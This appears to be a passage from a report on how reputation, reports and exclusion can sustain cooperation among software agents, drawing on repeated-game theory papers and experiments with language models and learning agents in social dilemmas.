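For an agent that responds to incentives, cheating again after each readmission is profitable only when exclusion is too short to deter the first offence, so the formula for $L$ already covers repeated cheating. With $v = 1$ and $\delta = 0.9$, an honest agent earns 10 in total. Suppose that another agent gains an extra 5 each time it cheats and does so whenever the group lets it back in. It earns 12.8 in total if each exclusion lasts 5 rounds, but only 6.7 if each lasts 20.

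The objection is more serious for agents that don't respond to incentives, for example because of a bug or a malicious owner. Over 1,000 rounds, an agent that cheats at every opportunity would have 167 victims if each exclusion lasted 5 rounds, 48 if it lasted 20, and only one if the first exclusion were permanent.

The group could lengthen the exclusion with each offence. If the first exclusion lasted 5 rounds and each later one lasted twice as long as the one before, the same agent would find only eight victims. But false reports would also lengthen honest agents' exclusions. An honest agent falsely reported once per 100 rounds of work would have spent about a third of its time excluded by the end of its sixth exclusion. A doubling rule would therefore need old offences to lapse after a long enough run of good conduct. The rule would also not work against an agent that could come back under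 a new name.

### Leniency in human networks

People become more forgiving when they can't be sure that a bad record is deserved. In *Cooperation and Punishment Mechanisms in Uncertain and Dynamic Social Networks* (Gallo, Riyanto and colleagues, 2022), groups of 12 people played a prisoner's dilemma for at least 25 rounds. Each person played with everyone they were linked to and had to choose the same action for all of them. Before each round, some pairs could cut their link or propose a new one after seeing each other's last five actions. In half of the treatments, a recorded action might differ from what the player had intended.

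When such errors were possible, people cooperated significantly less. In networks where they could change links often, they became less likely to drop a partner with a poor record and more likely to propose a link to someone with a poor record. In networks that changed slowly, this effect was marginal at best. Gallo and colleagues explain that a lenient player in a slowly changing network risks being stuck with a bad partner for a long time.

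The experiment shows that forgiving partners on the basis of doubt alone also protects real defectors. Cooperators usually form clusters that shut defectors out, but they failed to do so when records were unreliable. People were also more likely to defect after a long run of cooperation, since others might take the defection for an error. The experiment does not show that harsher players would have done better, because they would have cut off more innocent partners. People were most lenient when they could change partners quickly, as software agents usually can.

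### How learning agents judge an apparent defection

An agent could try to work out whether a defection was a mistake. Mahadew and Shock (2026), in *Intention Inference Under Execution Noise*, give learning agents a model of the partner's intentions and tell them how often actions go wrong. If errors occur 1 per cent of the time, an agent should excuse a single defection only if the agent was already more than 99 per cent sure that the partner meant to cooperate.

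It can excuse more if it looks at several rounds together. Let $h$ be the number of rounds it considers, $p$ now the probability that a cooperative partner stays cooperative for another round, and $\varepsilon$ the error rate. The largest number of defections it should put down to error is

$$k^* = \left\lfloor \frac{1}{2}\left(h + \frac{\ln\left(p^h/(1-p^h)\right)}{\ln\left((1-\varepsilon)/\varepsilon\right)}\right)\right\rfloor.$$

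With $p = 0.9$ and $\varepsilon = 0.01$, the agent excuses no defection when it judges each round separately. When it judges five rounds together, it excuses up to two defections, because a hostile partner would almost never cooperate in the other three by accident.

In simulations of 5,000 rounds with errors 5 per cent of the time, two agents of this kind cooperated more than agents that took every action at face value. Between error rates of 10 and 15 per cent, their cooperation collapsed to a quarter of rounds, below that of the simpler agents. Each agent mistook some of the other's errors for hostility and retaliated, which gave the other real grounds for suspicion. Cooperation did not collapse when an agent of this kind played against tit-for-tat, which does not update any assessment of its partner. A method of forgiving that works for one agent can fail when its partners also use it.

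### How language models respond to an offender

Early evidence suggested that language models do not forgive a partner that defects. In *Playing repeated games with Large Language Models*, Akata and colleagues (2023) matched GPT-4 with a partner that defected once and then cooperated in every later round. GPT-4 never cooperated with it again. They note that someone who knew the partner sometimes made mistakes might forgive a single defection.

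Newer models also rarely cooperate right after an opponent defects. *Large language models converge on competitive rationality but diverge on cooperation* (Affonso, 2026) tested 25 models in repeated games of known length. Claude Opus 4.6 cooperated 93 per cent of the time after its opponent had cooperated and 4.5 per cent of the time after its opponent had defected. For Gemini 3 Flash, the figures were 84 and 0.3 per cent. Affonso classes the Gemini 3 models as grudge-holders and the Claude model as close to tit-for-tat.

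These rates can't really separate the two types, because tit-for-tat, like a permanent grudge, never cooperates straight after a defection. It differs only in what it does once the offender has started cooperating again, and Affonso's figures don't isolate that case. The figures also pool all opponents, including some that always defect and deserve no forgiveness, and the most capable models played each game only once against each opponent.

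An agent may forgive quickly when the offender makes restitution. In *Competition and Cooperation of LLM Agents in Games* (2026), two agents each choose a number, and a higher number reduces the other's profit. In one test, the experimenters made one agent raise its number to about 5.6 in round six, and the other retaliated by choosing 5. In round seven they cut the offender's number to 2.5, so it gave up profit but offered no verbal apology, and the other agent returned to its cooperative choice of 3.75.

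Ufeoshi, Di Stefano and colleagues (2026) compare verbal apologies with compensation in *From Apology to Action*. They told two copies of the same model how the last round of a prisoner's dilemma had ended. Each copy could apologise, and both then chose an action for the next round. In a second experiment, a copy that apologised could also take over some of the other copy's penalty points. The table covers cases where one copy had cheated and the other had cooperated, which left the offender with 0 penalty points and the victim with 10.

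| Model | Victim cooperates after an apology in words only | Offenders that pay compensation, when they can | Victim cooperates after compensation |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.5 | 66% | 29 of 30 | 100% |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 46% | 8 of 30 | 100% |
| Claude Opus 4.8 | 76% | 14 of 30 | 43% |
| Mistral Large 3 | 21% | 30 of 30 | 3% |

GPT-5.5 and Gemini victims always cooperated after compensation, although Gemini paid it only eight times. The average payment was 4.4 points for GPT-5.5 and 5 for Gemini, and a payment of 5 points would leave both sides with the same penalty. Claude and Mistral offenders paid less, 3.7 and 3.5 points, but this probably doesn't explain such a large difference in cooperation. Some of the defections may have resulted from confusion, because the options had neutral labels. One Claude agent proposed that both sides "cooperate" by choosing the option that meant defection.

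An apology was not a reliable sign of what the offender would do next. Mistral offenders defected in 40 per cent of the cases where they had just paid compensation, and Claude offenders in 64 per cent. A victim that readmitted them because they had paid would often have lost again.

The offenders chose whether to pay, so the payment may not have caused the differences. The game ended after the next action, so the victim had no future trade to protect, and no third party had to decide whether to take the offender back. An open market would also pair different models, and a Mistral agent might not cooperate with a GPT-5.5 agent that had paid it compensation.

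## How far and how fast reports travel

Carol can't exclude Ann, or readmit her later, until she hears what Ann did to Bob. Until then, Ann can cheat Carol too. Slow news makes cheating more profitable, so agents can trust each other only with smaller jobs. To see how much the delay reduces cooperation, we assume for now that victims report honestly and that nobody blocks their reports.

### A race between Ann and the news

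Ann, Bob and Carol trade in pairs as before. Each pair meets about once a week ($\lambda = 1$), the discount rate $r$ is 0.1, and an agent that cheats on a job with an effort of $a$ earns $a + a^2$ instead of $a$. Ann cheats Bob, who never works with her again. The news reaches Carol at rate $\mu$ per week, so it takes $1/\mu$ weeks on average.

Ann can profit from cheating Carol only if they meet before Carol hears. The probability density of their first meeting at time $t$ is $\lambda e^{-\lambda t}$, and the probability that Carol has heard nothing by then is $e^{-\mu t}$. Discounting multiplies the payoff by $e^{-rt}$. The chance to cheat Carol is therefore worth

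$$\int_0^\infty \lambda e^{-(r+\lambda+\mu)t}\,dt = \frac{\lambda}{r+\lambda+\mu}$$

times what Ann would get by cheating her today. Honesty is worth $a + 2\lambda a/r$ to her, as before, so the highest effort at which she stays honest solves

$$\left(1 + \frac{\lambda}{r+\lambda+\mu}\right)(a + a^2) = a + \frac{2\lambda}{r}a, \quad \text{or} \quad 1 + a = \frac{1 + 2\lambda/r}{1 + \lambda/(r+\lambda+\mu)}.$$

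Ali and Miller (2013), in *Enforcing Cooperation in Networked Societies*, work out the case $\mu = \lambda$, in which Carol learns of the offence when she next meets Bob to trade. Their condition extends to other speeds, and to an agent with $n$ partners:

$$1 + a = \frac{1 + n\lambda/r}{1 + (n-1)\lambda/(r+\lambda+\mu)}.$$

The table applies this to Ann with her two regular partners, and to an agent with 200 partners that meets each about once every hundred weeks. Ali and Miller's formulas give the values 20, 13.2 and 10 in the third column. The other entries are this report's own calculations from the extended condition.

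| Rate $\mu$ per week | Average delay | Highest effort, 2 regular partners | Highest effort, 200 occasional partners |
|---|---|---|---|
| Instant | None | 20 | 20 |
| 10 | 17 hours | 18.3 | 16.5 |
| 1 | 1 week | 13.2 | 6.5 |
| 0.1 | 10 weeks | 10.5 | 1.0 |
| 0 | News never arrives | 10 | 0.1 |

With two regular partners, a week's delay removes about two-thirds of the increase in the limit that instant news would bring. For the group to keep half of that increase, Carol would have to hear the news within about 3.3 days on average.

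The same delay matters more for the agent with 200 occasional partners. It meets each partner only about once every hundred weeks, but it deals with about two partners a week, so with a week's delay it can expect to cheat about two more before word of the first fraud reaches them. The denominator of the formula is one plus the number of these further victims, with later ones counting slightly less. The delay therefore matters only relative to how fast a cheat finds new partners. A software agent that completes one job a minute, each for a different buyer, would find about 60 further victims if buyers took an hour on average to hear of the first fraud.

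The calculation probably overstates the loss because it keeps $\mu$ fixed no matter how many agents Ann has cheated. In practice, each new victim could also report her, so the news would spread faster as she cheated more agents.

### Cheating everyone at the same moment

Even instant reports add nothing if Ann can cheat all her partners at once. Suppose she meets all $n$ of her identical partners at the same time. By cheating them all, she gains an extra $na^2$ and loses future trade worth $n\lambda a/r$. The $n$ cancels, which leaves $a \le \lambda/r$, the same limit as under bilateral enforcement. Every partner is now a victim, so no third party is left to punish her. Ali and Miller point out that community enforcement helps in their model only because meetings happen at different times.

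A seller of software services could come close to this position, since it can accept many orders before it delivers any. Suppose the agent with 200 occasional partners abandons all $m$ of its unfinished jobs, and everyone hears at once. It gains $ma^2$ and loses future trade worth $20a$, so the highest effort is $20/m$. With ten unfinished jobs, that is only 2. A marketplace could limit how many unfinished jobs a seller holds, but the limit would do little if the seller could take more orders elsewhere.

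When dealings are simultaneous, punishment by third parties can still help deter cheating if the partners differ. Suppose Ann would gain 100 by cheating Bob and 100 by cheating Carol, and her future trade is worth 200 with Bob but only 50 with Carol. If each partner punishes only cheating against itself, she will cheat Carol. If both stop trading with her after any offence, she can gain at most 200 and would lose 250, so she stays honest. Lippert and Spagnolo's networks, where all partners meet at the same time, rely on this pooling of punishments. As Ali and Miller note, pooling helps some relationships but not all, because a relationship can support another only if it has more at stake than it needs to prevent cheating within it.

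### Networks that bring the news back to a cheat's partners

In Ali and Miller's model, agents hear news only from their trading partners. If Bob and Carol both trade with Ann but are connected only through her, Carol never finds out that Ann cheated Bob. No equilibrium then supports more effort than bilateral enforcement would. News can reach the cheat's other partners only if a path links them to the victim without passing through the cheat, which requires a cycle in the network.

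Short cycles work better than long ones. Suppose $n$ agents form a ring, and each trades with the agents on either side. After Ann cheats Bob, the news has to go all the way round before it reaches her other partner. If $q = \lambda/(r + 2\lambda)$, the chance to cheat that partner as well is worth

$$q + q^2 + \dots + q^{n-2}$$

times what she would get from it today. Each further term stands for one more agent that has to hear before the news arrives. With $\lambda = 1$ and $r = 0.1$, the highest effort is 13.2 in a ring of three, 11.3 in a ring of four, 10.6 in a ring of five and 10.3 in a ring of six. Six agents could therefore raise their effort from 10.3 to 13.2 by forming two separate triangles, although each would still have just two partners.

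In a clique, every agent trades with every other. The table shows the highest effort that Ali and Miller's formulas give for cliques of different sizes when news spreads at each trading meeting.

| Agents in the clique | Bilateral enforcement | News spreads through trade | Instant news |
|---|---|---|---|
| 3 | 10 | 13.2 | 20 |
| 4 | 10 | 16.2 | 30 |
| 6 | 10 | 21.7 | 50 |
| 11 | 10 | 33.8 | 100 |

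Larger cliques support more effort, but the gap between that effort and what instant news would support also grows. In a clique of eleven, Ann has nine other partners to cheat after Bob, and she can reach some of them before the news does. The figures in the third column assume that news spreads by contagion, but honest reports would spread it just as fast.

According to Ali and Miller's main theorem, when no agent can have more than $d$ partners, the best network divides the population into separate cliques of $d + 1$ agents, whatever the discount rate and however often partners meet. The proof relies on a measure they call viscosity, the discounted chance that an agent can cheat another of its partners before the news arrives. Cliques should have the lowest viscosity because the routes from a victim to the cheat's other partners are as short as possible. But the proof of this step is incomplete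 in their 2013 draft, so the theorem is less secure than the calculations for particular networks. The theorem also covers only equilibria in which partners keep behaving in the same way until somebody cheats.

Forming links takes resources. If each additional link takes no more than the one before, the whole population should form a single clique. If each additional link takes more, smaller cliques can be better. Agents who choose their own links may form too few, because a link that completes a cycle also helps agents who put no resources into it.

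Dividing a market into cliques would be a poor solution for agents that want to deal with strangers, because a buyer in a clique of eleven has only ten possible sellers. But agents can exchange messages without trading with each other. If Bob can write to Carol directly, they close the cycle around Ann without becoming trading partners. An open market could perhaps keep its wide choice of partners and add fast channels between buyers who use the same sellers.

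### When each agent's work benefits the whole group

Ann has so far cheated one partner at a time, but an agent's decision can also affect many others at once, such as how much checking to do for a shared list of fraudulent sellers. *Cooperation with Network Monitoring* (Wolitzky, 2012) studies this case. In each round, every agent chooses a contribution $x$, which lowers its own payoff by $x$ and raises each other agent's payoff by $f(x)$. Agents see only what their neighbours contribute. An agent that sees a neighbour fall short stops contributing too, so the news spreads by contagion.

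Suppose the network is fixed, and let $d(i,j)$ be the number of links between agents $i$ and $j$. If agent $i$ stops contributing, it saves $x_i$ in every round from now on. It loses the benefit of agent $j$'s work after $d(i,j)$ rounds. The highest contributions that the agents can sustain satisfy

$$x_i = \sum_{j \neq i} \delta^{d(i,j)} f(x_j),$$

where $\delta$ is the discount factor. Each extra link between two agents therefore multiplies the deterrent by $\delta$.

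In a large population, most agents can be too far away to matter. Wolitzky considers agents arranged in a ring, with $f(x) = \sqrt{x}$ and a discount factor of 0.5. Each agent can contribute 3.75 in a ring of 11 and 4.00 in a ring of 1,001. The extra 990 agents add almost nothing because most of them would hear of a defection too late. If all 1,001 agents could see each other, each could contribute 250,000, which is also the best level for the group.

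In many groups, who sees whom changes from round to round. If all agents are equally well observed and benefit equally from each other's work, Wolitzky shows that the effect of monitoring depends on a single number, its effective contagiousness:

$$\sum_{t=0}^{\infty} \delta^t \times (\text{expected number of agents who know within } t \text{ rounds}).$$

Suppose news of an offence can spread through a network of 64 agents in two ways. With the first, ten other agents know after one round and no one else ever finds out. With the second, the number of other agents who know is 1, then 3, 7, 15 and 31, and all 63 know from the sixth round on. At a discount factor of 0.5, the discounted sum of these numbers over all rounds is 10 for the first method and 6 for the second. At 0.9, the sums are 90 and 371. Agents should therefore prefer the faster method if they are impatient and the wider-reaching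 one if they are patient.

The same measure explains how group size affects cooperation. If every member gets the full benefit of each contribution, as with a shared list that anyone can read, cooperation depends on how many agents hear of an offence. That number usually grows with the group, so larger groups can sustain larger contributions. If members have to divide the benefit, cooperation depends instead on the share of agents who hear, which usually falls as the group grows.

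Wolitzky finds that, under fairly broad conditions, a channel that reliably informs a moderate number of agents supports more cooperation than an erratic one that sometimes informs nearly everybody and sometimes almost nobody.

An agent's position in the network affects how large a contribution it can sustain. Wolitzky calls one agent more central than another if it has at least as many agents within any given distance, those agents are at least as well placed, and so on. More central agents can always sustain contributions at least as large as those of less central agents, because others learn of their offences sooner.

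His measure does not rank every pair of agents. In one example, two triangles of agents are connected through a seventh agent. This middle agent has only two neighbours but is within two links of every other agent. Each of its neighbours has three neighbours but is further from the opposite triangle. The middle agent can contribute slightly more than either neighbour when the discount factor is 0.5 (3.48 against 3.43), but slightly less when it is 0.4, because distant observers then count for less.

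Patience can also change which network supports higher average contributions. The seven agents in this example can contribute 2.98 on average at a discount factor of 0.5 and 1.58 at 0.4. If they formed a ring, the averages would be 3.06 and 1.56 by Wolitzky's formula. (The paper prints 3.98 and 1.78 for the ring, which don't fit the formula for seven agents.) The ring has one link fewer, but no two agents in it are more than three links apart, which helps more when agents are patient.

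Adding a link never lowers the contribution any agent can sustain, but an agent may still prefer not to have the link. If everyone benefits from everyone's work, an agent can sometimes gain by cutting a link, because others then take longer to find out if it contributes less. If agents benefit only from their neighbours' work, an agent never gains by cutting a link, because it would lose a contributor as well as an observer.

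Wolitzky (2014), in a corrigendum to *Cooperation with Network Monitoring*, adds a condition to his main theorem. Suppose Ann and Carol benefit from each other's work, and Bob is the only link between them but benefits from nobody. Bob never contributes, so if Ann stops contributing, he can't warn Carol by stopping too. Ann and Carol therefore can't sustain any cooperation, although the original theorem could imply that they would. The paper's original applications remain valid. The example shows the limits of spreading news through actions alone. Bob could easily help if he could send a message, but he would need a reason to send it.

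### Long distances or tight clusters

In *Repeated Games Played in a Network* (Kinateder, 2006), agents can send truthful messages, which travel one link per round. All the agents play one large prisoner's dilemma together. Each earns 3 per round if everyone cooperates and 1 if everyone defects. A lone defector earns 4, but a defector earns only 2 if some but not all of the others also defect.

Let $d$ be the distance from a defector to the agent furthest from it. The defector earns 4 at first, then 2 until the last agent hears, and 1 from then on. It therefore does better to cooperate when

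$$2\delta + \delta^d \ge 1.$$

If all agents are neighbours, the discount factor must be at least 1/3. In a star, where everyone is connected only to a central agent, the centre still needs 1/3 but the outer agents need about 0.414. At a distance of three, the threshold is about 0.453, and it never exceeds 0.5 however large the network is. The network has little effect here because one neighbour reacting at once cuts the defector's payoff to 2, less than it would earn by cooperating. Slow news would do more damage in a market where Ann's other partners keep paying her in full until the news reaches them.

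Kinateder concludes that cooperation depends on a network's diameter, the longest distance between any two agents, not on how tightly its members cluster. He compares two networks of six agents. The first consists of two triangles joined by a link and has a diameter of three. The second has no triangles and a diameter of two. By the formula, agents in the second network need a discount factor of only 0.414, while some agents in the first need 0.453. The second network also has nine links and the first has seven, so the comparison doesn't isolate the effect of clustering, but it does show that cooperation in his model doesn't require clusters.

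This seems to contradict Ali and Miller, who recommend the tightest possible clusters, but the two models differ in who has to hear the news. In Ali and Miller's model, Ann trades in pairs, and only her partners can punish her. Those partners are close to each other in a clique, so it doesn't matter if the rest of the population never hears. In Kinateder's model, everyone takes part in the same game, so the punishment is complete only when the most distant agent has heard.

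An open market of agents probably falls between these cases. Agents deal in pairs, but a seller's next buyer could be anyone. If buyers choose sellers through a public directory, the buyers who need a warning about Ann may be spread across the whole network, so short distances matter more than clusters. If most buyers come through recommendations from earlier customers, a dense group of customers may be enough to spread the warning.

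### Why very patient agents hardly need a good network

Slow reports delay punishment by a limited number of rounds, and a patient agent cares almost as much about later losses as about earlier ones. At a discount factor of 0.5, punishment from an agent ten links away has about a thousandth of the effect of immediate punishment. At 0.9 it has 35 per cent of the effect, and at 0.999, 99 per cent. The table uses Wolitzky's formulas to show the highest contribution each agent in a group of 11 could sustain. The best level for the group is 25.

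| Discount factor | Agents in a ring | All agents linked |
|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 3.75 | 25 |
| 0.7 | 15.1 | 49 |
| 0.9 | 54.3 | 81 |
| 0.99 | 94.2 | 98 |

At a discount factor of 0.5, the agents reach the best level only if each is linked to every other. At 0.9 they can also reach it in a ring, so more links would not help. Kinateder proves more generally that, if reports are truthful, sufficiently patient agents in any connected network can sustain every outcome they could sustain if everyone saw everything immediately.

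How patient agents must be depends on the size of the network. In a ring of 1,001 agents, the most distant agents are 500 links apart. Even with a discount factor of 0.99, each agent can contribute only about 38,700, compared with the best level of 250,000.

Patience has a different effect when agents deal in pairs and choose the size of the job. Partners who are patient enough can enforce cooperation without third parties on any job they are likely to want. Two agents that meet every week can sustain an effort of 100 on their own if the discount rate is 0.01 instead of 0.1. Ali and Miller therefore consider community enforcement interesting mainly for agents that are too impatient to enforce cooperation in pairs.

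Patience also raises the limit on effort between strangers, who can't rely on repeated dealings with each other. For the agent with 200 occasional partners and news that takes a week, lowering the discount rate from 0.1 to 0.01 raises the limit from 6.5 to about 67. With instant news the limit would be 200, so the delay still removes about two-thirds of it. The delay matters in practice only if the agents have jobs that need more effort than 67.

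### Learning agents that average their neighbours' opinions

These models assume that agents know the equilibrium and follow it. *Gossip Agents* tests whether learning agents start to cooperate when they can exchange opinions, and varies how far the opinions travel. It uses a rule Morris DeGroot proposed in 1974, in which each agent repeatedly replaces its opinion with the average of its own and its neighbours' opinions.

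Suppose Bob, Carol and Dave form a line. Ann has cheated Bob, so his opinion of her is −1, while Carol and Dave have never dealt with her and start at 0. After one round of averaging, Bob is at −0.5, Carol at −0.33 and Dave still at 0. With more rounds, all three settle at about −0.29. Averaging spreads the news to Dave but also weakens it, because an agent that knows nothing about Ann counts as much as one that holds a neutral opinion after many dealings with her.

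In the experiment, each agent's opinions range from −1 to 1 and change when it sees others act. The agent then averages its opinions with those of every agent within a given broadcast radius. With a radius of zero, agents don't share opinions, and with an unlimited radius, every agent hears from all the others. Links change constantly as agents move or join new groups.

The first test is a prisoner's dilemma with 15 agents. In each of 1,000 rounds, they split at random into three groups of five, and each agent chooses one action to play against the other four. An agent raises its opinion of anyone who cooperates and lowers its opinion of anyone who defects while it cooperates. Agents that learned from the ordinary payoffs alone came to defect consistently. With reputation, agents cooperated in about 95 per cent of rounds, and changing the radius from 5 to 10 or unlimited made hardly any difference.

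The similar results don't show that reach is unimportant in general. *Gossip Agents* suggests that its agents could learn most of what they needed from their own observations. Two agents share a group in about 29 per cent of rounds, so after ten rounds an agent has met about 97 per cent of the others. In a market of thousands, it would have met very few. The comparison also lacks a condition with a radius of zero, which would show whether gossip helped at all.

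Another explanation for the high level of cooperation is that the agents learned from their own reputations as well as their payoffs. Each round's reward was an agent's payoff plus its reputation, which ranged from −1 to 1. Defecting raises an agent's payoff by 1 whatever the others do. But among cooperators, an agent that always cooperates gets a total reward of $2 + 1 = 3$ per round, and one that always defects gets $3 - 1 = 2$. Cooperating would therefore bring a higher reward even if nobody treated agents with bad reputations any differently.

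The reputation in this reward is also an average of the whole population's opinions, even when messages travel only a short distance. Local averaging changes individual agents' opinions but has little effect on the population average. Every agent therefore had a reason to care about its standing with the whole population, however far messages travelled. Agents in a real network would have no such population-wide score unless somebody computed it.

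The second test better indicates what difference the reach of reports makes. In Harvest, ten agents move around a grid and collect apples, which grow back faster where other apples remain. If the agents strip a patch, nothing grows there again. An agent can also fire a beam that removes another agent from play for a while. An agent's reputation with observers falls if it takes one of the last two apples in view or fires at an agent in good standing, but not if it fires at an agent with a bad reputation.

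Without reputation, the agents' average return fell to about 50 as they learned to exhaust the patches. With reputation, it rose above 110 at all three settings, including the one where agents did not share their opinions, so most of the improvement came from having reputations, or from being rewarded for them, rather than from gossip. Wider broadcasting raised returns somewhat further and led agents to leave apples for later more consistently. Agents that could hear everyone aimed their beams most accurately at those with bad reputations.

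But unlimited broadcasting also made returns less equal than no broadcasting did. *Gossip Agents* suggests, but does not test, the explanation that an agent with a bad reputation becomes known to everybody, so others repeatedly remove it and it has few chances to show better behaviour. A radius of 5 avoided most of this inequality and kept most of the gain in sustainability. If the explanation is right, agents that share reports widely also need a reliable way to readmit offenders.

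In both games the agents passed on their true opinions automatically, so none of them could spread a false opinion of a competitor or hide a bad opinion of itself.

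## Agents that can block a report

Ann, Bob, Carol and Dave form a line, and each deals and talks only with the agents next to it. Ann cleans data for Bob, Bob merges it with other data for Carol, and Carol sells the result to Dave. If Ann delivers uncleaned data, Dave can hear of it only from Carol, who can hear of it only from Bob. Bob may say nothing, since a victim sometimes gains by staying silent. If he does tell Carol, she has a reason not to pass the report on, because she might lose Dave's order. If Bob cheats Ann, she can complain only to Bob.

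### Which networks have a gatekeeper

*Collective action in networks* (King, 2017) defines a network as 2-connected if the remaining agents can still reach each other after any one agent is removed. Any two agents that aren't neighbours then have at least two separate routes between them, so no single agent can block a report. The table applies this test to networks of four agents.

| Network | Links | Agents that can cut others off | 2-connected |
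|---|---|---|---|
| Line | 3 | The two in the middle | No |
| Star | 3 | The centre | No |
| Ring | 4 | None | Yes |
| Complete network | 6 | None | Yes |

Adding a link between Ann and Dave turns the line into a ring. The star needs two extra links, because its three outer agents must be able to reach each other without the centre.

The test covers only one blocker at a time. In the ring, Bob and Dave together can cut Ann off from Carol, so two agents with the same owner should probably count as one.

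A second route also helps when messages get lost. In King's model, a message crosses each link with some probability, independently on each route. If that probability is 0.9, a report from Ann has an 81 per cent chance of reaching Carol through Bob, and a 96 per cent chance if it can also go through Dave. If Bob drops the report, it still has an 81 per cent chance of reaching Carol in the ring, but no chance in the line.

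### How a second route exposes a lie

Bob could also pass on a false report. *Communication with tokens in repeated games on networks* (Wolitzky, 2015) asks when agents that can talk only to their neighbours can do as well as agents that see everything. In its model, only the two partners see how their dealing went, and messages are cheap talk. If the network is 2-connected, talk can sustain every outcome that public information could. If it isn't, talk can't sustain all of those outcomes in some games.

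Suppose the four agents form a ring and Bob cheats Ann.

1. Bob tells Carol that his job with Ann went well.
2. Ann tells Dave that Bob cheated her, and Dave tells Carol.
3. Carol now has two conflicting reports, so she sends an alert to her neighbours, who pass it on.
4. All four agents stop cooperating for good.

Bob would do no better by sending Carol nothing. Every agent knows when each report is due, so a missing report also sets off the alert.

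Carol learns that somebody lied but not who, so the punishment falls on everyone. One false message from a malicious agent, or one transmission error, could therefore end all cooperation. If links lost one message in ten, as in King's example, false alerts would start almost immediately. Wolitzky's theorem shows what agents can achieve by talking over reliable channels, but this way of achieving it would be too fragile for an open market.

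An earlier version of the paper, Wolitzky (2013), *Communication with Tokens in Repeated Games on Networks*, also shows that announcements everyone hears can do as well as public information on any network, including a line. Both partners announce what happened, and everyone stops cooperating if the two announcements differ. Like Ali and Miller's simultaneous announcements, this fails if both partners hide the offence.

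### Why talk fails on a line

The problem arises even without Dave, in a network of just Ann, Bob and Carol, with Bob in the middle. Both sides of each partnership earn 1 from it per round while they cooperate. At a discount factor of 0.5, future trade with one partner is worth $0.5/(1-0.5) = 1$. Bob would gain an extra 1.5 by cheating Ann and an extra 0.4 by cheating Carol. Ann and Carol would each gain less than 1 by cheating him, so they stay honest.

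If everyone sees everything, both partners can abandon Bob after any offence. He would then lose 2, and he could gain at most 1.9 by cheating both at once, so he stays honest.

If Carol knows only what Bob tells her, he can cheat Ann and still send Carol the same messages and do the same work for her, so she can't tell that he cheated. He gains 1.5 and loses only Ann's trade, which is worth 1. Wolitzky's proof uses the same argument, which holds for any set of messages the agents might agree on.

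At a discount factor of 0.6 or more, Ann's trade alone would keep Bob honest, and his position as gatekeeper would do no harm.

### What a token proves

Wolitzky solves this by giving the agents tokens, which are all alike and have no value in themselves. An agent can pass tokens to a neighbour or keep them, but it can't pass on more than it holds. Messages don't have this limit, since Bob can say "five" even if nobody told him "five".

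In the example with Ann, Bob and Carol, a simple arrangement is enough. Ann gives Bob a token whenever he cooperates with her, and Carol cooperates with Bob only after he gives her one. Bob starts with none, so if he cheats Ann, he has nothing to give Carol and loses both partners. He can lie to Carol about having been honest with Ann, but only Ann can supply the token. Wolitzky compares the token to a dollar bill that Bob uses to buy Carol's cooperation.

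For the general theorem, the tokens must also show which of many possible outcomes occurred. The agents number the outcomes and check each other's reports by sending as many tokens as the reported outcome's number. Suppose Bob tells Ann that outcome 10 occurred and tells Carol that outcome 5 did.

1. Ann sends Bob 10 tokens to pass on to Carol.
2. Bob passes on only 5, to match what he told Carol.
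3. Carol sees the number she expected, adds 5 of her own and sends 10 back.
4. Ann expects 20 tokens. Bob has the 5 he kept and the 10 from Carol, so he is 5 short.

Ann now knows that something is wrong, so she withholds a large final transfer that Carol is expecting, which alerts Carol. If Bob had told Ann 5 and Carol 10, he would have had only 5 tokens to show Carol, and she would have caught him at once. Wolitzky proves that, with procedures like this, tokens can do whatever public information can on any connected network.

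The theorem needs several assumptions, and he gives examples where it fails without them:

- **The agents know the network.** If Carol can't tell whether Bob deals with Ann at all, he can cheat Ann and behave towards Carol as if he had never met her.
- **They know how many tokens each agent starts with.** If Bob may have a secret stock, he can pay Carol from it after cheating Ann.
- **Tokens are divisible.** With a fixed number of whole tokens, Carol's holding must at some point reach its maximum. From then on Bob can satisfy her without getting any more from Ann, so he can cheat Ann safely. If the agents halve the amounts each round, they never run out. A planner that issued new tokens every round could also solve this.

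Software agents would have trouble with the first two. In an open market, few agents know all of a seller's partners. Ordinary digital money would also be a poor token, because Bob could earn or buy it elsewhere and Carol couldn't tell whether it came from Ann. A dated receipt signed by Ann would avoid this. Wolitzky notes that unforgeable signatures would only make his positive results easier to prove. But Carol would still have to know that Bob had a job with Ann before she could ask for the receipt.

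### Partners who share a partner

A report that Ann cheated Bob may need to reach only one more of her partners, Carol. A link between two partners is supported if they share a third partner. If Ann, Bob and Carol all deal with each other, they form a triangle, and each link between them is supported.

Miller and Tan show how agents can use such triangles to sustain more cooperation than two partners could alone. Partners meet at random times and choose their effort, as in Ali and Miller's model, but here one moves first, so the other can respond at once if the first mover shirks. With one meeting a week, a discount rate of 0.1 and the same payoffs as before, each partner can earn an average of about 14.9 per meeting without a shared partner and about 19.6 with one, according to their equations.

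Excluding Ann would leave Bob and Carol with less to lose, as permanent ostracism does, so Miller and Tan have her keep working. After the offence, she must always move first when she meets Bob. In the example, she puts in an effort of about 10.1 and he responds with about 9.6. She gives up as much as she gets, so she earns nothing. Bob earns 19.6, exactly his average before the offence.

Bob's income doesn't change, so he can tell Carol the truth without losing anything, and he has as much reason as before to stay honest with her. Carol will also demand restitution once she knows. The same reasoning applies to every innocent agent that passes the report on, so none of them gains by blocking it.

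A guilty agent may still try to hide its own offence. If Ann has many partners who would hear about her from Carol, she may work honestly with Carol for a while and cheat the others first. But Miller and Tan show that reports between innocent agents spread fast enough to deter her.

Each agent needs to know only its own partners and which of them deal with each other. Suppose Ann and Carol deal with each other, and both deal with Bob and Dave, who have never met. After Ann cheats Bob, he tells Carol, who tells Dave. Dave needs to hear only that Ann is guilty, not what she did or that Bob exists.

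This result warrants caution for two reasons. First, agents must be able to bear large temporary losses, because in a normal meeting in the example, whoever moves first loses about 260 and the other gains about 299. Miller and Tan mention that accepting less effort could rule out such losses. Second, their 2021 draft leaves the formal definition of the strategies and beliefs to be added, and they still listed the paper as unpublished at a conference in July 2026, so the result is less secure than Wolitzky's.

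### Triangles without cliques

An agent can be part of triangles without belonging to a clique. Suppose Ann's ten partners form five pairs, and the two agents in each pair deal with each other. Ann then shares a third partner with each of the ten. This takes five links among her partners, while a clique of all eleven agents would take 45. The clique would support more effort but shut out strangers.

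Ann is a gatekeeper in this network because the five pairs can reach each other only through her. Each pair can still punish her for cheating either of its members, so her position hardly matters for keeping her honest. In a ring of four, no agent can block a report alone, but no two partners have a third partner in common. A network without gatekeepers therefore may not have shared partners, and vice versa, so the choice between the two again depends on which agents need to receive the report.

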